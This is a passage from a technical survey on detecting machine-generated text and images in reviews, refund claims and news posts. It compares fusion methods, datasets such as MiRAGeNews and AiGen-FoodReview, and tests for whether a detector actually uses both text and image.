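The invented scores from the earlier similarity rule, with means of 0.24 for authentic pairs and 0.30 for generated ones, show the difference this makes. Suppose the platform now flags every pair that scores above 0.32. Among 1,000 reviews, of which 100 are generated, it would flag about 31 generated reviews and 49 authentic ones, a precision of 39%. If the generated mean were 0.27 instead, it would flag only about 11 generated reviews and the same 49 authentic ones, and precision would drop to 18%. This is still better than picking reviews at random, but far too weak to justify removing any.

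A trained detector might make better use of the text. Sha and colleagues trained two detectors on Stable Diffusion images. One received the CLIP embeddings of both the picture and its caption, and the other received only the picture. On images from an open reimplementation of DALL-E 2, the detector that used captions was about 90% accurate, while the picture-only detector was barely better than chance.

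This is weaker evidence for reading the text than it looks, because the two detectors also used different image encoders. The one with captions used CLIP's pretrained encoder, while the other was a small network trained from scratch, and pretrained encoders often work better on unfamiliar generators. The detector with captions also did about as well on those images when another model wrote the captions from the pictures, so the original captions added little. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which adding the accompanying text to the same kind of features rarely improved detection by much.

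High similarity between text and image may not mean that they agree. *Multimodal Conditional Information Bottleneck for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that CLIP places generated images closer than real ones to text embeddings that were made by pooling many captions and have no particular meaning. Mismatched captions also partly separated generated images from real ones. Some of the similarity therefore seems to come from how CLIP represents generated images, regardless of what the post says.

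Another part comes from clutter. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) argues that CLIP favours simple pictures that show what the text describes and little else. It approximates the score as:

CLIP score ≈ shared information / √(information in text × information in image)

If a text contains 4 units of information and a picture shows exactly those 4, the formula gives 4 / √(4 × 4) = 1. A real photo that also contains 12 units of extra detail, such as napkins, elbows and other people's plates, scores 4 / √(4 × 16) = 0.5, although nothing in it contradicts the text. A forger could therefore lower a suspiciously high score by asking the generator to add more objects to the scene.

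The image detector by Zhang and colleagues compares pictures with machine-written descriptions. It scales the embeddings of the image and the description to the same length, subtracts the description's from the image's, and gives all 768 resulting numbers to a classifier. Its average accuracy was 90.9% on a test of mostly older generators. This accuracy doesn't show whether generated images were closer to their descriptions or further away, because the 768 numbers contain much more information than the distance between the embeddings.

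Newer generators may also produce images that match their text closely and have fewer visible flaws. *MiraGe* tested three image models and found that its detector's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 93.5% as the average similarity between images and prompts rose. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but if it holds, image detectors would most often miss the images that match most closely.

None of these measurements comes from customers' posts, and close agreement between text and image would mean different things in different kinds of post. Honest reviewers often photograph something they never mention, so an unusually close match could slightly strengthen other evidence that a review is machine-generated. In a refund claim, a close match should count for nothing, because the shop asked for a photo of the damage and an honest customer who reports a cracked handle will photograph it.

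## Combining the checks in one detector

A text detector, an image detector and a consistency check give a platform three scores for each post, which it must combine into one decision. Averaging them is simple, but text that looks very human can then offset the score of a plainly generated photo. A detector that receives the text and image together might avoid this, though some of these detectors still can't compare the two.

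### Four ways to join text and image

Late fusion keeps two separate detectors and combines their scores, for example by averaging them. A developer can replace either detector without retraining the other, and a moderator can see which half of the post raised the combined score. But each detector receives only its own half of the post, so late fusion can't detect a mismatch between the two, such as a review of ramen paired with a photo of a pizza.

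Early fusion joins the features before one classifier gives a verdict. The usual way is concatenation, which places the text's embedding and the image's embedding end to end in one long list. The classifier then has both halves, but if it is linear, meaning that it only multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, it still can't learn whether they match. Its score is always the sum of a part that depends on the text and a part that depends on the image:

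Score = a(text) + b(image)

Take a ramen review, a pizza review and a photo of each dish. Whatever the weights are:

[a(ramen review) + b(ramen photo)] + [a(pizza review) + b(pizza photo)] = [a(ramen review) + b(pizza photo)] + [a(pizza review) + b(ramen photo)]

The two matching pairs always have the same total score as the two mismatched ones, so no threshold can separate the matching pairs from the mismatched ones. A hidden layer, an extra stage of calculation between the features and the verdict, removes this limit. The classifier can then learn that a ramen review goes with a ramen photo, but only from examples, and it needs many if the text and image embeddings come from unrelated models.

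Cross-attention uses one half of the post to pick out the relevant parts of the other. The software divides the photo into patches and compares the text's embedding, q, with a list of numbers for each patch, kⱼ. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weight of patch j is:

wⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ)

Suppose a review praises squid-ink pasta, and q · k is 2 for the plate, 0 for the tablecloth and −1 for the wall. The weights are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The detector uses these weights to average the patches' features, so the result mostly describes the plate. Later layers can then check whether the pasta is black.

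Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era*, use cross-attention in both directions in GAHR, a detector that classifies news posts as true or false. GAHR also calculates the differences and products of the text and image features, so it can represent agreement directly. It still relies mostly on the text. It classified 91.0% of posts correctly on the team's own dataset, Weibo26, and 88.8% when retrained without the images. Without the text, it classified only 64.1% correctly, barely more than the roughly 62.5% it would get by labelling every post true. It also classified a false story about a museum in Zibo as true, because the picture had been generated to fit the story. A detector can use cross-attention to learn whether text and image agree, but agreement doesn't show that either is true or authentic.

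A fine-tuned vision-language model has the most capacity to learn how text and image relate. It turns the image into a series of embeddings and processes them in the same layers as the words, so it can repeatedly compare any word with any part of the picture. It may also have learned relevant facts in its earlier training, such as how boba differs from sago. But fine-tuning rewards only the right verdict. If odd textures in the photo are enough to reach that verdict, the model gets no extra reward for comparing the photo with the text.

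More elaborate fusion doesn't necessarily work better. *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?* (2025) sorts captioned AI-generated images into misinformation, satire and art. A small neural network was 65.4% accurate with only the captions, 62.9% with only the images and 71.6% with the two concatenated. A version with self-attention, in which all the features can influence one another, peaked at about 70%. Every image in the test was AI-generated, so the results show that using both caption and image helps identify a post's purpose, but they don't show whether it helps detect generated content.

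### The MiRAGeNews dataset

The clearest test of fusion on fully generated posts is *MiRAGeNews* (2024). Huang, Dugan and colleagues started with 6,500 captioned photos from the New York Times. They gave each caption to GPT-4 and asked for a fictional one that "could be considered harmful or misleading" but kept all the original names. They then used the false caption as the prompt for Midjourney 5.2, an image generator they chose for its realism and fairly lenient moderation, adding the words "News photo style" and asking for the same proportions as the real photo. As with AiGen-FoodReview, the picture is generated from the text, so the two should usually agree.

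The team split the authentic and generated pairs into 12,500 for training and validation and 500 for testing. To test the detectors on unfamiliar material, they collected 250 authentic pairs each from the BBC and CNN and had GPT-4 write false captions in the same way. Two other image generators, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL, each made pictures for those captions, which produced four out-of-domain test sets of 500 pairs each. The publishers and image generators were new, but GPT-4 still wrote all the false captions, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, so the text part of the test is easier than it looks.

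Huang and colleagues also tested 112 students from a graduate course on language processing. Each student judged 20 pairs, three students judged each pair, and the majority vote counted. The students spotted 60.3% of the generated images and 53.5% of the generated captions, and they accepted 97% of the authentic pairs. Someone guessing would have accepted only half of the authentic pairs, so the students did better than guessing, although Huang and colleagues call their performance about as good as guessing.

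The paper also reports that students caught only 45.8% of generated pairs, counting a pair as caught if they suspected either half. This figure can't be lower than the 60.3% for images if both figures describe the same votes, because anyone who spotted a generated image also caught the pair. The caption result is hard to interpret too, because the appendix describes the question as whether the caption raised suspicions of fake news. A student could suspect that a caption was false without thinking that a machine wrote it.

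### What fusion added on MiRAGeNews

The team's detector, MiRAGe, is separate from the image detector *MiraGe* discussed earlier. Its image half combines a linear classifier for the whole picture with 300 smaller classifiers, each trained on crops of one kind of object. The smaller classifiers are meant to catch local flaws such as merged fingers. The text half combines a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings with 18 caption features that a language model helped find.

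Huang and colleagues tried both kinds of fusion. Their late fusion averages the outputs of the two halves without further training, and their early fusion trains a linear layer on the joined features. They also retrained HAMMER, the detector that learns whether text and image agree, on the same data. The last column of the table, calculated from the two before it, shows the precision each detector would have if one pair in ten were generated.

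| Detector | Accuracy, in-domain | Accuracy, out-of-domain | Recall, out-of-domain | False-positive rate, out-of-domain | Precision at one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 98.0% | 77.1% | 71.3% | 17.2% | 32% |
| Text only | 83.2% | 75.5% | 91.6% | 40.6% | 20% |
| MiRAGe, late fusion | 98.4% | 83.7% | 91.0% | 23.6% | 30% |
| MiRAGe, early fusion | 98.4% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 11.8% | 42% |
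| HAMMER, retrained | 99.4% | 82.3% | 70.8% | 6.2% | 56% |

On familiar material the image detector is already so accurate that adding the text corrects only two more pairs out of 500. On unfamiliar material, late fusion is 6.6 points more accurate than the image detector alone. It raises recall from 71.3% to 91.0%, but it also raises the false-positive rate from 17.2% to 23.6%, wrongly flagging 118 of the 500 authentic BBC and CNN pairs instead of 86.

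A more lenient detector explains only part of this change. Average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, rises from 85.9% to 93.8%, so the combined score also separates the two groups better. It is uncertain how far this would carry over to other language models, because the text half, which caught 91.6% of the false captions from the new publishers, had learned from thousands of captions that GPT-4 wrote from the same prompt.

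Late fusion has the best out-of-domain accuracy, and Huang and colleagues chose it as the final version of MiRAGe. It never compares the photo with the caption, and their early fusion can't learn whether the two match because it uses a linear layer. The gain in MiRAGeNews therefore comes from having two sources of evidence about the origin that the text and image share.

HAMMER can make that comparison, and Huang and colleagues suggest that inconsistencies between text and image help it with unfamiliar pairs. This is doubtful because the pictures were generated from the captions. HAMMER can also learn directly from traces of generation, which seems a more likely explanation. Late fusion's lead over HAMMER is small and depends on one of the four test sets. On BBC items with DALL-E 3 pictures, late fusion is 85.4% accurate and HAMMER 77.2%, but HAMMER is slightly ahead across the other three.

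On a platform, HAMMER could easily rank above late fusion. The test sets contain equal numbers of authentic and generated pairs, which favours a detector that flags a lot. If only one pair in ten were generated, more than two thirds of late fusion's flags would be wrong, compared with fewer than half of HAMMER's, so a platform that picked the detector with the highest published accuracy would get a lot of complaints. A higher threshold would reduce late fusion's false alarms, so these figures don't prove that HAMMER is the better detector.

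A larger dataset appears to show a much smaller gain from using text and images together. In *RU-AI*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) matched 245,895 captioned photos and voice recordings with machine-generated versions of each. Using embeddings from the LanguageBind model, their classifier was 69.8% accurate on text, 76.5% on images and 77.1% on both together. When they added noise to the data, accuracy on both together was 64.6%, slightly lower than on text alone. With a different embedding model, ImageBind, adding text to images raised accuracy on clean data from 67.8% to 71.5%.

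These results may not measure fusion. The classifier's input layer is the size of a single embedding, and the training data contained equal amounts of text and images, which suggests that the classifier received either a caption or an image each time, never both. If so, the 77.1% shows how well one classifier handles both kinds of content, not whether a post's text helps to judge its image.

### Averaging and mixed pairs

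Averaging the text and image scores works well when a pair is either entirely authentic or entirely generated, as in MiRAGeNews. It works badly on mixed posts, such as a typed complaint with a generated photo, and many of the posts a platform has to judge are mixed.

MiRAGe averages logits. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so a probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and a positive logit means that the detector considers generation more likely than not. The combined probability is:

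p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(text logit + image logit) / 2))

The table applies this to two invented posts. The last column gives the probability that the text, the image or both are generated, which is 1 − (1 − p for the text) × (1 − p for the image). The formula assumes that each detector's probability is accurate and that the text and image have independent origins.

| Post | Text logit | Image logit | Probability from averaging | Probability that either half is generated |
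|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text and photo, with faint signs | +1.2 | −0.4 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Human text with a plainly generated photo | −3.5 | +3.0 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.5, averaging catches the first post, which the image detector alone would have passed. It misses the second, even though the image detector gives a 95% probability that the photo is generated. The text detector gives an even higher probability that a person wrote the text, and averaging counts that as evidence that the photo is real.

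Inferring that a photo is authentic because its text is human-written works in MiRAGeNews, where human captions always come with authentic photos, but it is a serious mistake in a refund claim. A dishonest customer can type the complaint and attach a generated photo, and the more natural the complaint sounds, the more likely the detector is to accept the photo as authentic.

An alternative is to flag a post when either detector flags it. If each has a false-positive rate of 5% and their errors are independent, the combined rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%, or about 88 false alarms on 900 authentic reviews instead of 45. Adding a consistency check with the same error rate would raise the combined rate to 14.3%. If the detectors tend to make mistakes on the same posts, the combined rate is lower, though never below the highest individual rate.

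To keep the combined false-positive rate of two detectors at 5%, a platform would have to limit each to about 2.5%, which lowers recall. If each detector instead has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, the either-one rule catches 96% of fully generated posts but only 81% of posts that pair human text with a generated photo, because the text detector can add only false alarms when the text is human.

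A platform can use different rules for different kinds of posts. For a refund claim, it could act only on the image score, since an honest customer may well have a chatbot write the complaint. For reviews, the decision to use the text score depends on whether the platform bans AI-assisted writing. Either policy requires a detector that reports separate scores for the text and the image.

Training such a detector requires data with separate labels for text and image, such as Weibo26. This dataset contains 15,154 Chinese news posts, of which 5,583 have no generated content. In the other 9,571, either a language model wrote the text based on a real news photo, or an image model created the image based on text from a real post. Three reviewers had to approve every generated example.

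GAHR was 82.1% accurate at recognising generated text in Weibo26 and 99.4% accurate at recognising generated images. It caught 70.4% of the generated texts and wrongly flagged 11.7% of the human ones. The six image models used for the dataset date from 2023 and 2024 and generated whole images, so images from newer models and small edits would probably be harder to detect.

However, these scores don't measure how well fusion works. To compare fairly with single-modality detectors, the team removed the images from GAHR for the text test and the text for the image test. The results therefore come from two separate detectors, which is all the either-one rule requires.

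Weibo26 also has the opposite gap to MiRAGeNews, because it contains no posts in which both the text and the photo are generated. A detector given both could learn from MiRAGeNews that a generated photo comes with generated text, and from Weibo26 that it comes with human text, but neither rule holds on a real platform. A training set would need all four combinations of human and generated text and photos, with enough of each that the origin of one half doesn't predict the origin of the other.

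### Detectors built for reviews

Several detectors combine text and images for reviews, but "fake" means something different in each. In *Multimodal Detection of Fake Reviews Using BERT and ResNet-50*, Veluru, Erukude and Marella (2025) use early fusion. BERT, a language model for analysing text, turns the review into 768 numbers, and ResNet-50, an image classifier, turns the photo into 2,048. The combined 2,816 numbers pass through a hidden layer of 512 units before the detector gives a verdict. They report 93.4% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for the text alone and 84.5% for the image alone.

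There are good reasons to doubt this apparently strong evidence for fusion. Veluru and colleagues describe fake reviews as the work of bots, paid agents or AI models, but don't explain how anyone established which reviews in their data were fake. They describe the data as newly collected from food delivery, hospitality and shopping platforms, but it is very probably AiGen-FoodReview, which they don't cite. Both datasets have 20,144 pairs, the same 60/20/20 split and the same arrangement of files. Only the review length doesn't fit, since they give an average of 23 words and AiGen-FoodReview's reviews are much longer.

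If it is, Veluru and colleagues' results are surprisingly poor. Gambetti and Han reached 99.4% on AiGen-FoodReview with BERT on the text alone and 99.2% with ResNet-50 on the images alone, both higher than Veluru and colleagues' combined detector. The gain Veluru and colleagues found from fusion would then mostly come from having trained their single-modality versions badly. Gambetti and Han also tried concatenation, using CLIP embeddings, but scored 98.5%, less than with text or images alone. They suspect that CLIP's limit of 77 tokens lowered the score. FLAVA, which processes words and image patches together, did slightly better than their single-modality detectors, at 99.8%.

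The labels may also be the wrong way round. In the data files that Gambetti and Han published, 1 means machine-generated and 0 means authentic, while Veluru and colleagues describe 1 as genuine and 0 as fake. If they used the files unchanged, their accuracy would be unaffected, but they would have mistaken real diners' reviews for the fakes. They also credit the detector with noticing exaggerated praise beside unrelated pictures, which would be odd in a dataset where the fake pictures were generated from the text. Their reported F1 score of 0.934 is higher than both their precision (92.7%) and their recall (93.1%), which is impossible because F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

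The detector in *Mitigating the Proliferation of Fake Image-Text Reviews* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a more careful design. It takes all of a review's photos instead of one, looks for patterns across them, and then relates them to the text with co-attention, a two-way form of cross-attention. It also uses measures of how attractive the photos are, alongside the usual image features. Using several photos makes sense for restaurants, because one picture may show the dish in the review and another only the doorway.

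Their target, though, is deceptive reviews in general. People can write these and take the photos themselves, so good results on the "real-world dataset" wouldn't show that the detector recognises machine-generated content.

*PRISM*, a master's thesis at the University of Dayton (Tran, 2026), tries to do something narrower, which is to separate genuine human reviews from ones that people polished with AI, either by making the text more enthusiastic or by altering the photo. Tran treats all the polished reviews as misleading, which fits Yelp's rules. A platform that allows polished text, as Amazon and Trustpilot do, would want PRISM to report altered photos separately.

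### OmniVL-Guard and its successor

General vision-language models used to be poor at this task without extra training. In the MiRAGeNews test, GPT-4o flagged none of the authentic New York Times pairs but caught only 3.6% of the Midjourney ones. By 2026 researchers were fine-tuning such models to act as a single detector for text, images, videos and text-image pairs.

*OmniVL-Guard* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind RamDG, builds its detector on Qwen3-VL-8B. Large commercial models wrote their reasoning for a small set of examples, and the team kept about 6,700 in which both the verdict and the reasoning were sound. After training on these, the detector wrote reasoning for more examples, and the team again kept the good ones. Three rounds of this, plus some especially hard cases, produced 73,000 worked examples.

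The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the detector tries several answers and training favours the better ones. This stage produced most of the improvement. Accuracy on pairs was 63.6% after training on the worked examples alone and 75.5% after reinforcement learning.

The successor, *OmniVL-Guard Pro* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), gives the model tools to search the web, crop and zoom into the picture, find faces, and scan for unusual edges before it gives a verdict. The table compares the two versions with earlier detectors. The "new pairs" are from MMFakeBench, a dataset that none of the specialised detectors were trained on.

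| Detector | Text | Images | Pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B, not fine-tuned | 89.2% | 65.3% | 58.4% | 57.4% |
| AMD | – | – | 65.3% | 59.1% |
| HAMMER | – | – | 71.2% | 61.8% |
| FKA-Owl | – | – | 72.1% | 62.3% |
| OmniVL-Guard | 96.2% | 93.1% | 75.5% | 79.4% |
| OmniVL-Guard Pro | 97.4% | 94.7% | 78.9% | 81.7% |

The lead on new pairs is large, at nearly 20 points over the best older detector. The text, image and pair columns measure different tasks, so the lower scores on pairs don't show that adding a second modality makes detection harder. The text examples come from collections of true and false news. The image examples are generated or manipulated pictures. The pairs include swapped faces, altered captions and, from NewsCLIPpings, untouched photos with the wrong captions.

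A real photo with a false caption therefore counts as a correct detection, so a platform enforcing a rule against generated content can't use the 78.9% accuracy to estimate how well the detector would work. The figure also doesn't show which of these problems the detector misses.

The tools matter most when the evidence lies outside the post. On RealFact, a test of claims about recent events, OmniVL-Guard Pro was 86.5% accurate with all its tools and 62.3% without web search. The team also trained a second model to score the detector's reasoning 0, 0.5 or 1, based on whether its searches and observations supported its verdict. Training multiplies the reward for a correct verdict by that score, so a correct verdict with no real support gets no reward. This is meant to prevent the kind of faulty evidence that MIC sometimes gave for correct verdicts.

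Web search would help much less with a refund claim, because the useful records are the shop's own. Neither OmniVL-Guard paper tests an agent that can access such records.

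## Testing whether a detector works and uses both text and image

A detector that receives a post's text and photo may still use only one of them, or score each separately without comparing them. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether it does either of these. High accuracy can also come from quirks of the test data that are absent from a platform's posts. The tests below, run in this order, can distinguish these cases.

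| Test | What to run | What the result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baselines | One detector trained only on the texts, another only on the images | If either is almost perfect, these posts can't show much benefit from reading both |
| 2. Full detector | The detector with both inputs | A clear lead over both baselines means the second input adds evidence, but not that the detector compares the two |
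| 3. Blanking | The full detector with a blank image, then with blank text | No loss means the detector can do without that input; a large loss means it relies on it |
| 4. Swapping | The full detector after swapping photos among the generated posts, and separately among the authentic ones | No loss means the detector doesn't use the match between text and photo; a loss means it does |
| 5. New data | The full detector on generators, sources and dates missing from its training | A large fall means much of what it learned applies only to the training data |

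The baselines need as much care in training as the full detector, since weak ones make any combination look good.

### Blanking one input

A tester can blank an input by replacing the photo with a white image, or the words with the filler tokens that models use to pad short texts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Multimodal Misinformation Detection by Replaying the Whole Story*, did this with five false-news detectors on three older datasets. Removing the images usually made little difference to performance, while removing the text lowered it much more.

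Sharma and Patil (2026), in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, found the opposite: images mattered more than text. They trained 675 detectors, covering every combination of five image encoders, five text encoders, three kinds of fusion, three classifiers and three news datasets. On MiRAGeNews, where accuracy averaged about 88%, removing the images lowered accuracy by 26.6 percentage points, and removing the text lowered it by 8.5. Images also mattered more on the other two datasets. The disagreement is probably partly due to the data, since every fake in MiRAGeNews has a generated picture, while many older false stories came with an ordinary photo.

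Some of the accuracy loss comes from the blanking itself. With logistic regression and late fusion, removing the MiRAGeNews images cut average accuracy from 91.4% to 60.7%, but AUC only from 0.965 to 0.873. The detectors still ranked most generated pairs above authentic ones, but the missing image had shifted the scores, so the old threshold no longer separated them well. MiRAGeNews reports 83.2% accuracy for a detector trained only on text, so the captions contain much more evidence than the blanking test suggests.

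As with MIC, a detector that never trained on blanked inputs may handle them badly. A tester should therefore report AUC as well as accuracy, and compare the blanked detector with the baseline trained on the same input. Blanking some inputs during training can also prevent the detector from relying on only one of them. Without random text removal, the detector in *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) had a recall of only 50.0%.

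Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, combine the blanking results into a cooperation score. Writing A for accuracy:

Cooperation = A(text, image) − A(text, blank) − A(blank, image) + A(blank, blank)

The last term is the accuracy of always choosing the more common class. Suppose a detector scores 95% with both inputs, 90% with text alone and 80% with the image alone, on a test with classes of equal size. Its cooperation score is 95 − 90 − 80 + 50 = −25 points, so the text and image mostly provide the same evidence. If the detector scored 50% with either input alone, its cooperation score would be +45 points, because it would need both inputs.

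### Swapping photos within a class

For the fourth test, the tester shuffles the photos among the generated reviews, then does the same among the authentic ones. A generated ramen review may now come with a generated photo of pizza. Shuffling doesn't change whether a text or photo is generated, but few texts still match their photos. A detector that relies only on signs of generation should score the same as before.

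*Perceptual Score* (2021) shuffles one input across the whole test set instead. This also pairs generated photos with human text, so accuracy could drop because the text and image no longer match or because one is generated and the other is not. Hu and colleagues separate swaps within a class from swaps between classes because the two can have opposite effects that cancel out.

A more thorough version scores every text with every image. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, use those scores to calculate what the detector would output if it could only add a text score to an image score:

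Additive score of a post = average score of its text with all images + average score of its image with all texts − average of all scores

Suppose a detector gives a score of −2 to a ramen review with a ramen photo and to a pizza review with a pizza photo, and +2 to the two mismatched pairs. The scores for each text average 0, and so do the scores for each image, so every additive score is 0 and no longer separates matched pairs from mismatched ones. If the detector had scored the text and image separately and added the results, its additive scores would be the same as its original scores.

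Hessel and Lee checked the method on artificial data that requires comparing the inputs, where removing the comparison lowered a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%. On seven ordinary tasks with social media posts, such as predicting sentiment or popularity, removing it often lowered performance little or not at all. This was true even of some models that had outperformed a linear one, so beating both baselines doesn't prove that a detector compares text with image. The method needs 250,000 scores for 500 posts, and Hessel and Lee suggest using random samples of about 500 posts when a test set is large.

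Sharma and Patil's results suggest that comparing the text with the image doesn't raise scores on MiRAGeNews either. Logistic regression can't learn whether the text and image match from their embeddings joined end to end, yet it averaged 91.6% on this dataset. XGBoost, which combines decision trees and could learn this, averaged 89.7%.

### The results on AiGen-FoodReview

Gambetti and Han report results for the first two tests but not the other three. Their test set was a random fifth of the dataset, about 4,029 pairs. The error counts in the table follow from the accuracy figures.

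| Detector | Input | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, as released | Text | 44.9% | 2,218 |
| CvT-13 image detector, as released | Image | 73.7% | 1,061 |
| GPTNeo, fine-tuned | Text | 99.68% | 13 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Image | 99.21% | 32 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | Both | 98.46% | 62 |
| FLAVA, fine-tuned | Both | 99.80% | 8 |
| Random forest on simple features | Text | 95.5% | 183 |
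| Random forest on simple features | Image | 98.2% | 73 |
| Random forest on simple features | Both | 99.0% | 42 |

OpenAI's detector, built in 2019, did worse than guessing. It caught 3.5% of the generated reviews, and its reported precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 12% of the authentic ones, so the reviews it flagged were more likely to be authentic than the ones it didn't. Detectors fine-tuned on this dataset did much better, but they also learned patterns specific to it.

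FLAVA's lead over the best text-only detector, GPTNeo, is five pairs. If the two detectors made their errors on different pairs, the standard error of the lead is √(8 + 13) ≈ 4.6 pairs, so the lead is about one standard error. An exact McNemar test, which Sharma and Patil use for such comparisons, considers only the pairs that just one detector got right. In the best case for FLAVA, GPTNeo also misclassified all eight pairs that FLAVA did. The detectors would then differ on five pairs, all of which FLAVA got right, and two equally good detectors would produce a split at least that uneven 6% of the time. If none of their errors overlap, the figure is 38%.

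These results therefore can't show that reading the photo as well as the text helps. The photo could have corrected at most 13 pairs, or 0.32 percentage points, because the text alone was already almost enough. CLIP made 49 more errors than GPTNeo, a difference much too large to be chance, but this may be due to CLIP's short text limit.

The random forests do better with both inputs. Adding the text features to the image features removes 31 errors, a difference of about three standard errors even if the two versions never failed on the same pair. But the text features measure readability and predictability, and the image features measure properties such as brightness and colour. None of these features indicates whether a review of ramen comes with a photo of ramen, so swapping photos within a class would probably make little difference to the forest's results.

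### Shortcuts in the photos

The simple image features in AiGen-FoodReview may include a shortcut, which is a feature that separates the classes in one dataset but is unrelated to how the content was made. The two features that contributed most to the combined random forest's predictions measure colour balance, which is how closely the colours in one half of a picture mirror those in the other. For one of them, authentic photos average −0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.14, while generated images average −0.48 with a standard deviation of only 0.02.

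If these values are roughly normally distributed, 95% of generated images fall between −0.52 and −0.44, compared with only about 21% of authentic photos. Labelling every image in that range as generated would classify about 87% of a balanced test set correctly. A single cut-off at −0.52 would get only about 77% right, because it would also flag every authentic photo above −0.44. This may be why logistic regression, which can't pick out a range within a feature, scored only 78.2% on the image features, while the random forest scored 98.2%.

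Image format may explain part of this, though that is an inference Gambetti and Han don't test. The DALL-E 2 images are all 256-by-256-pixel squares, while customers' photos usually vary in size and shape. If the colour-balance measure depends on size or shape, images of the same format would get similar values whatever they showed. A related measure, of how evenly a picture's shapes balance, has almost the same average and spread in both classes, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that DALL-E 2 composed more symmetrical pictures.

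Detectors have learned to recognise image formats before. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) studied GenImage, a large dataset in which the authentic images are JPEGs and the generated ones are uncompressed. A detector trained on GenImage correctly accepted 80.5% of uncompressed photographs of real faces as authentic, rising to 94.8% after light JPEG compression and 100% after heavy compression. Compressing a photograph can't make it more authentic, so the detector had partly learned to recognise JPEGs. Detectors also made more mistakes on authentic photos that were close in size to the generated images in their training data. Removing both biases raised accuracy on unfamiliar generators by more than 11 percentage points.

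AiGen-FoodReview stores all its images as JPEGs, which avoids the crudest form of this problem, but the images may have been compressed differently before that. A better test would crop every image to a square, shrink them all to the same size, say 200 pixels, save them with the same settings and retrain the detectors. Shrinking only the customers' photos to 256 pixels would leave traces of resizing in one class. Saving every image at the same quality may not be enough. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, doing so halved one detector's spurious improvement under compression, and most of what remained came from one generator's low-resolution images.

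### One prompt's writing style

The text has a different weakness, because all the generated reviews come from one version of GPT-4-Turbo and one prompt, an example OpenAI supplied for writing restaurant reviews. They average 57.8 on the Flesch scale, where higher means easier to read, while authentic reviews average 79.9. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a cut-off at 68 would sort about 90% of the reviews correctly.

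Difficult prose is a poor basis for a detector because a forger could ask the model for short sentences and plain words. It isn't strictly a shortcut, though, since it comes from the model and the prompt. The prompt also included the restaurant's name, so the generated reviews may mention it more often than diners' reviews do, and a detector could learn that too.

### Splitting by generator, source and date

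A random split gives the test set the same generators, restaurants and years as the training set. To find out which of these a detector relies on, a tester should change one at a time. To change the generator, the tester leaves one out of training and tests on its output. To change the source, the tester keeps all reviews of a restaurant, and all reviews by the same person, on one side of the split. To change the date, the tester trains on older posts and tests on newer ones.

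AiGen-FoodReview supports only some of these tests. It covers 3,238 restaurants with about six reviews each, so it could be split by restaurant. But its machine-generated content comes from only one text generator and one image generator, and its authentic reviews all date from 2019 to June 2022. Testing a detector on current reviews and the output of current models would require new data.

Weibo26 is more useful here. Shen and colleagues used two text generators and six image generators, so a tester could leave each out in turn. The dataset's posts date from 2024 to 2026, but none has both generated text and a generated image.

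A detector that scores well on both text and images in familiar data can lose much more accuracy on one than on the other when the data is unfamiliar. *IVT-Guard* (2026) presents a detector trained on text, images and video. Its accuracy on images fell from 99.0% on familiar data to 92.3% on unfamiliar data, while its accuracy on text fell from 98.8% to 97.6%. Its error rate therefore rose almost eightfold for images and about doubled for text.

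Detectors can do much worse on a dataset they weren't trained on. Sharma and Patil's detectors averaged 57.8% accuracy when trained on MMFakeBench and tested on MiRAGeNews, and 55.4% when the datasets were swapped. Those trained on MiRAGeNews averaged 44.9% on a third dataset, VLDBench, with an AUC of 0.49, about what guessing would give. Part of the drop comes from a change of task, because detectors must identify generated pairs in MiRAGeNews but disinformation articles in VLDBench. A fair test on new sources has to keep the same definition of what the detector should flag.

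### Benchmarks that need only one input

*VERITE* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) found that some standard tests for false-news detectors don't require both text and image. It compared similar detectors trained on text, on images and on both. On a widely used Twitter dataset, the image-only detector was 83.7% accurate, while the two that used both inputs scored 79.7% and 80.5%. On COSMOS, a set of news pictures and captions, the text-only detector scored 72.6%, while the two that used both scored 61.8% and 66.9%.

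The team traced this bias partly to the posts. The Twitter dataset was built to test image verification and contained many edited pictures. It also had only 410 training images for more than 16,000 tweets, so a detector could learn the pictures and ignore the words. In a sample of 200 COSMOS pairs, 41% combined a false claim, such as that dead people had voted, with a loosely related picture. Wang and colleagues found that text mattered more on what appears to be the same Twitter dataset, so the choice of detector can also affect the result.

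Papadopoulos and colleagues responded by building VERITE, a test set that uses each picture and each true caption twice. They started with 338 fact-checking articles about miscaptioned images. For example, a picture of a railway bridge that collapsed near Murmansk in June 2020 appears once with a true caption and once with the false claim that the damage happened during the war in Ukraine in 2022. The true caption also appears with a photo of a collapsed bridge in Chile. The team removed giveaway words such as "allegedly" and rewrote the captions in a common format.

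The result is 338 true pairs, 338 miscaptioned images and 324 true captions with the wrong picture. An image-only detector gives a picture the same label whether its caption is true or false, so it can get at most one of the two pairs right. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed (338 + 324) / 1,000 = 66.2%. The limit for a text-only detector is 67.6%.

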